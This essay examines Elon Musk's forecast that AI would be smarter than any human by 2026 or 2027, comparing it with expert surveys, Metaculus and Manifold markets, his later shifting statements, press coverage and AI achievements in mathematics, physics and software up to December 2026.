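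odds after hearing the forecast = odds before × (chance he would make it if it were true / chance he would make it if it were false)

Suppose that before hearing Musk's forecast, a reader gives AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026 a 5 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 19. If Musk would have said the same thing whatever the state of AI, the reader would have no reason to change the estimate. If he were twice as likely to say it when it was true as when it was false, the odds would rise to 2 to 19, or about 9.5 percent.

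Musk's best defence is that he sees xAI's unreleased models, so he might be more likely to say "this year" when it is true than when it is false. But he had the same access in 2024, when he wrongly chose 2025. Readers would need another argument to go below 5 percent, because his record alone gives no reason to think he is more likely to say "this year" when it is false.

### The missing definition

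Small differences in wording can change a forecast by decades. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. A machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought the question through.

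Traders on Manifold had a similar problem defining AGI. One commented that OpenAI's o3 model would write a better essay than a 16-year-old, but that the teenager would finish a Pokémon game much faster. The same trader took AGI to mean AI that is at least as good as a human at everything, but found it unclear whether "human" meant the average person or the best one.

Musk's phrase is clearer on that point, since "any human" includes the best, but it leaves open how many fields count. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, had already published a definition that Musk could have adapted to fill this gap. Its "top-human-expert-dominating AI" equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work, which is the strict reading with a small allowance for exceptions. Without a definition, Musk's forecast is hard to score, but it could still be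 true, and an AI far ahead of everyone at nearly everything would satisfy any reasonable definition.

### Unsolved technical problems

Hassabis and LeCun had said at Davos that today's systems lack abilities such as continual learning and planning. Marcus complained mainly about reliability. In September, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) still listed "not make stuff up" among the things smart people can usually do and machines struggle with.

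An account run by three copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 commented on the Manifold question, citing the copies themselves as evidence that the date was too early. Each time their context window filled up, they lost their working memory and had to reconstruct it from notes. This memory problem was real, though a language model's opinion about AGI may just repeat its training data.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had replied to the technical objections three weeks before Davos. He compared deep learning to Godzilla, saying it "has hit (and smashed through) many walls". He did take seriously its limits in continual learning and in learning from few examples. He thought human-level performance on both might be only a few years away, but he wasn't sure.

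Kokotajlo also doubted that AI needed either ability to speed up AI research. Companies could train models on far more varied and much longer tasks, and regularly update them with what all the working copies had learned. Faster research might then supply whatever was still missing. This is a good argument against treating today's gaps as permanent, but much weaker support for Musk's date, because each step takes time and Kokotajlo himself thought a dramatic change in 2026 unlikely.

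### The AI Futures Project's model

The group was well known for expecting AI to advance fast. In April 2025 it had published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence. Its new model, from the end of December 2025, predicts AI progress in three stages.

1. **Coding.** The model starts from METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete. METR counts the time a human expert would need, and calls the longest task that AI completes at a given success rate its time horizon. The model extends this trend until AI could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. It allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI speeding up its own development, and for each doubling of the horizon being easier than the last.
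2. **Research judgment.** The model estimates how quickly AI would learn to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher.
3. **Self-improvement.** With AI doing all the research, the model estimates how soon it would match top experts at virtually everything and then surpass them.

Nobody knows how long the time horizon must be before AI can replace the coding staff. Kokotajlo asked whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. A 100-year horizon is 1,200 times as long as a one-month horizon, or about ten doublings. At the recent pace of roughly four months per doubling, that choice alone moves the date by almost three and a half years.

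The group warned against trusting the model completely, because many of its inputs are intuitive guesses. The median date for a superhuman coder was 2027 or 2028 in an earlier version and about 2032 in the new one. Most of the change came from correcting how the model handled AI's contribution to its own development, and less came from new evidence.

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland used their own judgment to adjust the model's results. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance of full coding automation by mid-2027, 50 percent by mid-2032 and 90 percent by 2085. In the model, coding automation comes before AI that dominates top experts, so on the strict reading he must have put the chance of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026 below 10 percent.

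Kokotajlo gave a 9 percent chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026. The phrase has no resolution criteria and could cover a sudden acceleration of AI research as well as AI smarter than any human. Although his timelines are unusually short, 9 percent is far below what most people would understand by "might". The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's timelines had since become only slightly shorter.

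### Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from its users, who enter a range of dates or probabilities for an event. Its best-known AI question is when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. To qualify, according to Longterm Wiki, a single system must pass a Turing test (holding a conversation that people can't tell from a human's), show robotic skills, and score highly on exam questions (MMLU) and programming problems (APPS).

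The combined forecast barely moved around the time of Musk's talk. A question on Manifold (2025) recorded it as May 2033 on 24 December 2025. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* showed April 2033 on 26 February 2026, based on about 1,800 forecasters. Any effect of Musk's forecast on their opinions was too small to see.

By some time between July and October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus had moved to 8 November 2030, almost two and a half years earlier than the February median. According to an update to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, many experts who had doubted short timelines during 2025 suddenly began predicting in early 2026 that AI would soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Musk therefore spoke at Davos just before, or just as, expert opinion moved in his direction.

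This question is a poor match for Musk's milestone because it requires robotics, and he seems to have excluded manual skill. Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, for which the median in the same later reading was 3 September 2027, within Musk's outer deadline. The median answer to a third question, on how long superintelligent AI would take to follow weakly general AI, was 28 months. Adding the two medians gives about January 2030, but this is only a rough guide because medians don't strictly add up and far fewer people answered the third question.

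A Manifold market addressed Musk's nearer deadline more directly. Manifold's users trade shares in a prediction with play money, and the share price serves as the probability. On 22 February the price implied a 5 percent chance of AGI before 2027. By May it had fallen to 3 percent, according to Manifold, even as many experts' timelines were getting shorter. Traders may have thought too little time remained, since at least a third of the year had passed with no AGI announced.

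The question resolves "yes" only if someone creates and publicly announces a system that can, in theory, perform any intellectual task a human can. The question's creator has left the site, so moderators will decide the outcome. At least one trader expected them to be conservative, and the price partly reflects that expectation.

Two other features of the market distort the price in opposite directions. One trader argued that "no" was the only reasonable bet, because play money would be worthless to anyone if AGI arrived. Such bets make the probability look too low. But someone who bought "no" at 95 in February had to wait ten months to receive 100, a gain of about 5 percent. Traders with better uses for their play money would not bother to make that bet, which leaves the probability too high. The difference between 3 and 5 percent therefore means little, but neither effect could plausibly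 hide a probability of 50 percent.

A much smaller market, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*, cited Musk's claim that 2026 was the year of the singularity. In March it gave a 12 percent chance that OpenAI would officially claim to have achieved AGI before 2027, and 10 or 11 percent each for Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. These numbers are compatible with the lower ones, because a company can claim AGI without having built it. The market had only about ten traders, so its numbers are weak evidence.

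### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, began a three-year series of surveys called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with members of the public and superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

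The panel's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, about three months after Davos. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform an employee at the 90th percentile, someone better than nine in ten of their colleagues, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with people's performance in 2025.
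- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

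This milestone is easier than Musk's in one way. An AI that outperformed nine in ten physicists but not the best one could meet the institute's definition but would fail the strict reading of the Davos forecast. The milestone is harder in other ways. Musk did not require the AI to be on sale or affordable, so an unreleased model that cost a hundred times a lawyer's salary could meet his standard. An AI that was better overall than any one person would also pass the broad reading of his forecast even if it did badly in a few occupations, whereas the institute's definition requires it to succeed in every occupation. A footnote to the institute's post has a different summary, in which AI must beat "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is closer to Musk's standard, but the two-part definition is the one that accompanies the results.

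The question is also about what the panel will agree on, and agreement could come years after the AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute had already revised an early report after readers found an error in how it presented a similar question about the panel's own future judgment, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

The panel's shorter-range forecasts suggest that its members expect AI to advance too slowly. The survey asked for the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar miss, in which a mid-January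 forecast about software tasks looked too conservative by early March. The experts' date of 2050 may well be too late for the same reason. Even if it is decades too late, Musk's date could still be too early.

### Why a median date gives no probability for 2026

Several of these forecasts are medians, and the others are probabilities for a fixed deadline.

| Forecast | What has to happen | When | Result |
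|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | "Things going crazy", with no criteria | 30 December 2025 | 9 percent by the end of 2026 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | AI can replace a leading project's coding staff | End of December 2025 | 10 percent by mid-2027; median mid-2032 |
| Metaculus, recorded on Manifold | General AI, including robotics | 24 December 2025 | Median May 2033 |
| Metaculus | The same | 26 February 2026 | Median April 2033 |
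| Metaculus | The same | Between July and October 2026 | Median 8 November 2030 |
| Manifold | Someone creates and announces AGI before 2027 | 22 February 2026 | 5 percent |
| Manifold | The same | May 2026 | 3 percent |
| Manifold, small market | OpenAI claims AGI before 2027 | March 2026 | 12 percent |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that affordable AI beats 90th-percentile professionals | April to May 2026 | 80 percent before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
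| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | The same | April to May 2026 | 80 percent before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. It doesn't show how the probability is spread over other dates. Two forecasters could both give a median of 2050 and a 25 percent chance by 2039, but differ widely about 2026. One might spread the 25 percent evenly over the years to 2039, which leaves about 1 percent for the rest of 2026. The other might think that current methods will either succeed almost at once or fail for decades, and put 15 of the 25 percentage points on 2026.

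Kokotajlo kept the same median but widened his range on both sides, a change the median alone would not show. This raised the probability he gave to a dramatic 2026 and also left a 6 percent chance of no AGI even in 2050.

A group's median forecast can also hide a minority who expect AGI very soon. Murphy and colleagues found that, across the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement among the experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

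The panel's median of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives this century, to which experts gave only an 80 percent chance. Multiplying the two figures gives

chance of AGI by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40 percent

The same calculation gives a 20 percent chance by 2039 and a 60 percent chance by 2065, so the typical expert would reach even odds only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two separate answers. Even so, the typical expert's probability for 2026 must be below the 20 percent for 2039, and is probably far below it.

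Metaculus forecasts imply a similar upper limit on the probability for the end of 2027, the deadline Musk committed to more firmly. In the reading from the second half of 2026, forecasters gave general AI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 26 March 2028, and therefore less than that by the end of 2027. Some of their doubt was about robots, so a forecast of purely intellectual ability could have been higher, but it would have to be several times as high to match Musk's "no later than next year."

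## How Musk moved the date during 2026, and what critics said of the press

In the months after Davos, Musk moved his forecast from the end of 2026 to 2027, and in September he said it might take until 2028. In November he announced that "super intelligence" had already arrived. Gary Marcus had argued in September that Musk was quietly postponing the same old forecast and that most technology reporters let him do it.

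### In court and in The Economist

On 28 April, Musk was the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he accused of breaking its commitments by becoming a for-profit company. When his lawyer asked for his views on AI, he told the jury, "My guess is AI will probably be smarter than any human... next year", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he expected this "as soon as next year", which presents the date he thought most likely as the earliest possible one.

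At Davos, Musk had given 2027 as the latest date for AI smarter than any human, and said it might arrive a year sooner. In court, he gave 2027 as his best guess, which leaves room for a later arrival. This weakened the forecast without changing the year. His being under oath adds little weight to it, because nobody could prove a guess false.

His next forecast concerned a different milestone. On 23 July *The Economist* published a 90-minute interview by its editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, who had moderated Amodei and Hassabis's session at Davos. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript from the site CEOInterviews.AI, Musk says that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" and adds, "Roughly five years is my guess." After that, he says, AI could do everything better than humans, "apart from being human perhaps".

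Five years from July 2026 is mid-2031, which fits the "2030 or 2031" Musk gave at Davos. But he had also said in an April 2024 interview that AI would surpass all of humanity in five years. His date had therefore moved back by 27 months, the full time between the two interviews.

The Russian newspaper Kommersant later summarised the July forecast as AI handling any task better than a human within five years (Kommersant's *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей* (2026)). That is a fair summary of his follow-up remark, but without the part about all of humanity, it looks as if he had postponed his date for AI smarter than any one human to 2031. His next two posts made clear that he hadn't.

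### Anything digital, then every field

On 31 August Musk replied on X to Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel. He wrote that AI "will be able to do anything digital" at "a superhuman level by the end of next year". He explained in brackets that he meant work "that doesn't require shaping atoms".

The date is the latest one he gave at Davos, but this time he did not hedge. The word "digital" narrows the claim, although perhaps not by much, since he had probably not counted manual skill before. It does exclude laboratory science, which requires physical work such as mixing chemicals. The claim is still very demanding, because "anything" and "superhuman" together amount to the strict reading for all work on a computer.

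Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) pointed out that the forecast excluded physical work. The Indian newspaper also listed fields that Musk had supposedly named, including law, accounting and customer support, but his post mentions none of them. The newspaper took the list from a summary circulating on X.

About three weeks later Musk replied to François Chollet, an AI researcher who had reposted his own 2021 prediction that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Chollet said it was looking more obvious by the day. Musk called the prediction conservative and wrote that AI would "beat all fields" before 2027 was over, with "maybe 2028" as his outer limit (Mehta, 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*).

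Chollet expected physicists, biologists and archaeologists to depend on computing, which would still allow people to lead those fields, whereas Musk predicted that AI would outdo the people in them. Mehta noticed this difference and added that it was unclear what "beating" a field would mean.

If Musk meant the strict reading at Davos, the September post postpones his forecast by up to a year, because at Davos he had ruled out anything later than 2027 and in September he no longer did. If he meant the broad reading, AI that beats humans in every field is a harder milestone, and he could expect it later without contradicting himself.

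### "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived"

On 22 November Musk appeared to declare the matter settled, writing on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." Investment Watch Blog (2026) embedded the post. Six days later *Elon Musk coincide* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, reported that he agreed the age of the singularity had come.

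Taken literally, the post means the Davos forecast came true more than five weeks before its deadline. It also contradicts what Musk had written two months earlier, unless superintelligence can arrive a year or more before AI outperforms humans in every field.

There are two reasons not to take it literally. One is that Musk had been using "superintelligence" as another name for AI since early October. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to adopt the term at the end of September, on the grounds that "artificial" suggests something fake. Musk backed the change in a post that said "No more AI" in Kommersant's Russian version, and Vedomosti's *Маск призвал называть ИИ суперинтеллектом* (2026) reported it as a call for everyone to switch. But this doesn't explain his use of "unequivocal", which would be an odd word to add if he meant only that AI exists.

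The other reason is that Musk used the same greeting for Tesla's self-driving software. *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a forum post that copied an item from the news site The Ticker, reports that Musk announced superintelligence in a reply to Liv Boeree, a former poker champion. It reports that on the same day he also wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in version 15 of the software. He had already said in January that the singularity had begun, a claim Hassabis called very premature.

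Reporters can easily mistake this vocabulary for a forecast. On 19 October, Musk wrote that many people, possibly including himself, would be "one-shotted", a gaming term for losing to a single blow, by "super persuasive super intelligences". The post was about persuasion and gave no date, but Kommersant's headline presented it as a statement that AI would surpass most people's intelligence. EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) was more careful, noting that he had not defined "one-shotted" or explicitly called the intelligences AI.

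About a week after the announcement, Musk again spoke of AI surpassing people as a future event. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a hedge fund, had written to his investors that robots might mine gold on asteroids by the early 2030s. Life.ru's *Люди уступят машинам* (2026) reported that Musk agreed about the potential of AI and robots, which he expected to surpass humans at everything, but stressed that timing was what mattered for investors. The report includes no date from him.

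In early December, Musk said on Tim Pool's podcast that in 10 to 15 years there would most likely be billions of robots, and AI would be several orders of magnitude smarter than all humans combined. The headline of Kunitsyna (2026), *Маск*, for the Russian news site Vesti, left out the orders of magnitude, so he seemed to have moved his date for AI smarter than all of humanity from 2031 to between 2036 and 2041. He was describing a far higher level of intelligence. AI could pass all of humanity in 2031 and still need years to become a thousand times smarter, which is three orders of magnitude.

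The table compares these statements with the dates he gave at Davos.

| When Musk spoke | What he forecast | Target date | A postponement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April, in court | AI smarter than any human, "probably" | 2027 | Partly: he dropped 2026, and the deadline became a guess |
| 23 July, in *The Economist* | AI beyond the sum of human intelligence | About mid-2031 | No, or by a few months, since he had said 2030 or 2031 |
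| 31 August, on X | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | No, but the claim leaves out physical work |
| September, on X | AI that beats all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | Yes, by up to a year, if he meant the strict reading at Davos |
| 22 November, on X | "Unequivocal super intelligence" | Already here | No, he announced success |
| Early December, on Tim Pool's podcast | AI several orders of magnitude beyond all humans | 2036 to 2041 | No, this is a higher level |

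Musk's earliest date for AI smarter than any human therefore moved a year later between January and April, but he had said only that it "might" happen by the original date. His outer limit stayed at the end of 2027 through August and then moved slightly later.

### Marcus's complaint

Marcus published his essay on 2 September, two days after the post about digital work. He opened with what he called Musk's "bold new prediction" of AI smarter than any human by the end of next year, then said the quotation was from April 2024. Marcus wrote that Musk had "quietly" pushed the date from 2025 to 2027, and that this was Musk's usual method. He had offered Musk a million-dollar bet on the new date too, and again Musk did not respond.

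Marcus's larger complaint was that reporters mostly repeat what chief executives predict without examining it. His example was an email he had received that morning from *The Information*, a technology news site, which relayed Musk's predictions of a billion humanoid robots, each five times as productive as a person. Marcus credited the site with explaining why Musk wanted to build the robots, but wrote that it "didn't even *try* to evaluate" the predictions. He thought it should have examined Musk's record on dates and asked why Musk always erred in the direction that helps his share price. He argued that political reporters do this all the time, while technology reporters seldom do.

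To show what a reporter could have learned with one question, he asked Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Brooks called the robot forecast a "hallucination". He said no humanoid robot in use was "even on the same continent as 1% as productive as a human", and that the rate of improvement was "not even 0.1 per year", without giving a unit. Even on a generous reading, in which robots gain a tenth of a person's productivity every year, they would need 50 years to become five times as productive as a person. This calculation assumes steady progress, which Musk would dispute.

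Marcus also cited weak productivity figures from the San Francisco Federal Reserve as a sign that AI had barely affected the economy. Those figures measure the past, so they are consistent with a forecast of sudden change.

Marcus named two journalists as exceptions, Minton Beddoes for her interview with Musk and Ronan Farrow of *The New Yorker* for challenging Sam Altman earlier in the year. He thought a *TIME* interview had been too easy on Altman. In it, Altman said that a year earlier he had not expected a short-term path to superintelligence, but that now "it may happen". Marcus called such remarks whoppers and recalled Altman's claim, thirteen months before, that GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. Altman is a weaker example than Musk, because he hedged and told the interviewer that he had changed his mind, which is what Marcus wants forecasters to do.

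### Does Musk move his dates to help his share price?

Musk did move the date, but comparing his 2024 forecast directly with his August 2026 post leaves out Davos. He had already moved from 2025 to 2026 or 2027 by Davos, and the August post only repeated 2027. The 2024 forecast was also about AI smarter than any one human, while the August post was about AI that is superhuman at everything digital, which is a higher level of ability in a smaller domain.

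The essay's argument about Musk ended with a prediction that readers could come back "in two years (or two weeks)" and find nearly identical forecasts with later dates. The "maybe 2028" post appeared three weeks later.

Musk's motive is harder to establish, though he certainly has an interest in short timelines. Air Mail's *The View from Here* mentioned the Davos forecast alongside his lawsuit, which could hurt a competitor, and the coming sale of SpaceX shares, which would help pay for an AI company that had been burning a billion dollars a month in mid-2025. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, went public in June. From then on, unlike in January, Musk's statements about AI bore directly on the share price of a company that sells AI.

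There is little sign that Musk's forecasts raised the value of his companies. None of the market reports on 22 January credited the Davos forecast with Tesla's gain, and by the July interview SpaceX's value had fallen from a peak of 2.6 trillion dollars to 1.6 trillion, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. The forecasts could still have been meant to promote the companies.

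Marcus goes too far in saying that Musk's errors are "invariably" self-serving. In the same July interview, Musk said that Anthropic currently led in AI and that Chinese companies had a "good chance" of becoming the leaders at some point. Someone only promoting his own AI company would be unlikely to volunteer either opinion.

Sincere optimism would also explain a series of dates that are too early. "People don't realise that what I'm saying will come to pass", Musk told The Economist, which compared his view of himself to Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. His earlier forecasts offer a rough test. If he chose dates only to sell something, they should have been reasonable when he had no AI company to promote. Yet in July 2020, after leaving OpenAI and before founding xAI, he expected AI vastly smarter than humans within five years. That favours sincerity, though Tesla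 was already selling self-driving software. But when he founded xAI in 2023 he expected AGI in 2029, and within nine months he had brought the date forward by about four years, which fits the sales explanation better.

Musk could be both a sincere optimist and a salesman, since people find it easy to believe what profits them. The difference affects how much anyone can learn from his next date, because a sincere optimist should still adjust his dates to what he sees inside his company, while a salesman might not.

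### Reporters who checked

Much of the coverage in the second half of the year supports Marcus. RIA Novosti's *Маск рассказал, когда ИИ станет умнее человечества* (2026) repeated the July forecast without commenting on Musk's record, and Jin's *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (2026) did the same with the September forecast. Ingham's *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (2026) went further, basing advice to small British companies on the July forecast. She reasoned that if Musk was "even roughly right", their office software was on course to surpass its users within five years, and she took his timeline as a sign that the cost of waiting was rising. She did not mention that Musk had also given a five-year timeline in 2024.

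Other outlets did challenge Musk's forecasts. Before the essay appeared, Gizmodo, Electrek and Sherwood News had pointed out that his earlier dates for AGI had proved wrong or were about to. Xi Chunying (2026), in *马斯克与《经济学人》主编谈了90分钟*, an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, called the July forecast very radical and said that surveys of AI researchers were generally more cautious. Free Press Journal mentioned in general terms Musk's habit of making aggressive predictions. Journalists were also discussing the problem among themselves. In May, Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism in the Age of Techno-Kings* (2026) had discussed a new book on Musk under the line "How Elon Musk is colonizing the future". These few exceptions do not refute Marcus, who had written that the press "very rarely" challenges Musk.

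Mehta listed Musk's forecasts in order but misread the trend. In 2017 he expected AI to outperform humans at everything around 2030 to 2040, in 2024 he said the end of 2025, and at Davos he said the end of 2026. She concluded that his timeline "keeps shrinking" and that he had "once again brought forward" his date. The date did move earlier between 2017 and 2024, but it has moved later since then, including in the September post she was reporting.

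Minton Beddoes also challenged Musk's date less than Marcus's praise of the interview suggests. When Musk said five years, she repeated "In five years" and asked what life would be like. She pressed him much harder on danger. He had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and she asked whether he would board one of his rockets if it had the same chance of blowing up. In its article on the interview, The Economist wrote that his choice to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests", but it did not compare the five-year forecast with his earlier dates. It argued that his predictions deserve attention whether or not one believes them, because few people do more to shape the future.

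Within three days of the questioning, Musk had called Minton Beddoes "a traitor", Tom (2026) reported in *Toys out the pram! Elon Musk brands journalist ‘a traitor’*, for The London Economic. She had challenged several of his claims, and the conversation also covered immigration and his prediction of civil war in Britain, so the insult is little evidence of how he responds to questions about AI dates in particular.

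## What AI could and could not do by early December 2026

In early December 2026, neither Musk's nearer deadline of 31 December nor his outer date of the end of 2027 had passed. AI had already met the narrow reading of "smarter than any human", in mathematics. There was a good case that it had also met the broad reading, though people could reasonably disagree. It had not met the strict reading.

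### Mathematics and the narrow reading

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer, but irregularly, as numbers grow. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explained that Riemann connected this pattern to the zeta function. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros of that function lie on one line, except for some that are easy to find.

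The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Alpöge published no paper for people to read. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, in a joint statement titled *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the logic.

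Few people had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. In August Anthropic had reported that Claude improved a related result but "couldn’t resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself". In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalled being asked at a dinner the night before the announcement whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that he was no longer sure of such things. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote a book on superhuman AI with Nate Soares, as saying that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

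In October, OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presented the proof, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

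On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude constructed one that does not, so the answer is no. The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras described the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

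Scores rose just as fast on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems run by the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the revised version of Tier 4, the hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent.

Gary Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AI could have found it alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) pointed out that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that no new technique had yet emerged from it. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, a great feat that led to little else.

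His point about guidance is fair for the Riemann proof but not for AI mathematics in general. Torres cited a *Quanta* article reporting that OpenAI had released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counted 722 manuscripts in the same release. On either count, no mathematician has ever settled so many open problems at once. Some people who prompt these systems are not experts. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) mentioned a 16-year-old who had solved combinatorial problems with AI on her laptop.

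The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt, a doubter, had also changed his mind. In March 2025 he mocked predictions that AI would be better than people at everything. The discussion that followed led him to bet against AI being able to write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. He had conceded the bet by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

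AI therefore meets the narrow reading of the forecast, at least for solving mathematical problems. Mathematicians also decide which problems are worth solving, and Hassabis counts inventing an important conjecture as part of AGI, so someone could still deny that AI leads mathematics as a whole. But Musk named no field at Davos, and the narrow reading is the easiest one for his forecast to meet.

### Physics, software and the broad reading

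Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree about how much the Riemann proof matters, but they agree that AI could find it because a computer can check a proof. Marcus thinks this makes mathematics a special case, because few problems in medicine or business have answers that a computer can verify. Yudkowsky thinks the same methods will work on anything that someone can test, including the task of improving AI. The broad reading depends partly on how much intellectual work can be checked the way a proof can.

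AI could do difficult calculations in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, ranging from the flow of a fluid over a flat plate to quantum gravity. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day without AI, but a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to write and run programs, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under 3 dollars per problem. The physicists had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found that the errors were in the human solutions.

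Even without web access, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46. Many of the problems need formulas from specialist papers, so the models had evidently memorised much of the literature. Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once, so small differences between scores mean little.

These results fit the broad reading closely, because it compares AI with one person. Chandra and colleagues doubted that any physicist had the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of their problems. They concluded that the best AI systems exceed any individual in breadth and match world experts at calculation even within a specialty.

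Software is the other strong case. METR's time horizon at 80 percent success was only about three hours in the spring, but with supervision AI can do far bigger jobs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described translating about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language into another in 11 days, with one engineer overseeing Claude, a rate of almost 50,000 lines a day that no programmer could match by hand.

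To match these systems, one person would have to be a leading mathematician, a specialist in a dozen branches of physics and a programmer who worked impossibly fast. Someone using the broad reading of Musk's forecast could reasonably conclude that it had already come true.

Another judge could reasonably decline to call AI smarter than any human, because most of the evidence comes from tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result. If the tasks also include running a project for a year, or learning an employer's taste as Patel's video editors do, one capable person might still be better overall than AI. The broad reading of Musk's forecast allows AI some weak spots, but he did not say how many or how serious they could be.

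### Where people were still ahead

On the strict reading, AI has not reached the milestone if the best human is still ahead in even one intellectual field, and physics research is one such field. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems 56 projects that 42 physicists had built from their own past research. Each system received a short brief like the one a supervisor might give at the start of a project. It had to search the literature, choose its methods, do the research and write a paper.

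To pass, a system had to get the right numerical results and write a paper that met every requirement the physicist had marked as essential. Each system made 168 attempts, three at each project. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 times, or 27.4 percent. In another 18 percent of its attempts, the numbers were right but the research or the paper fell short.

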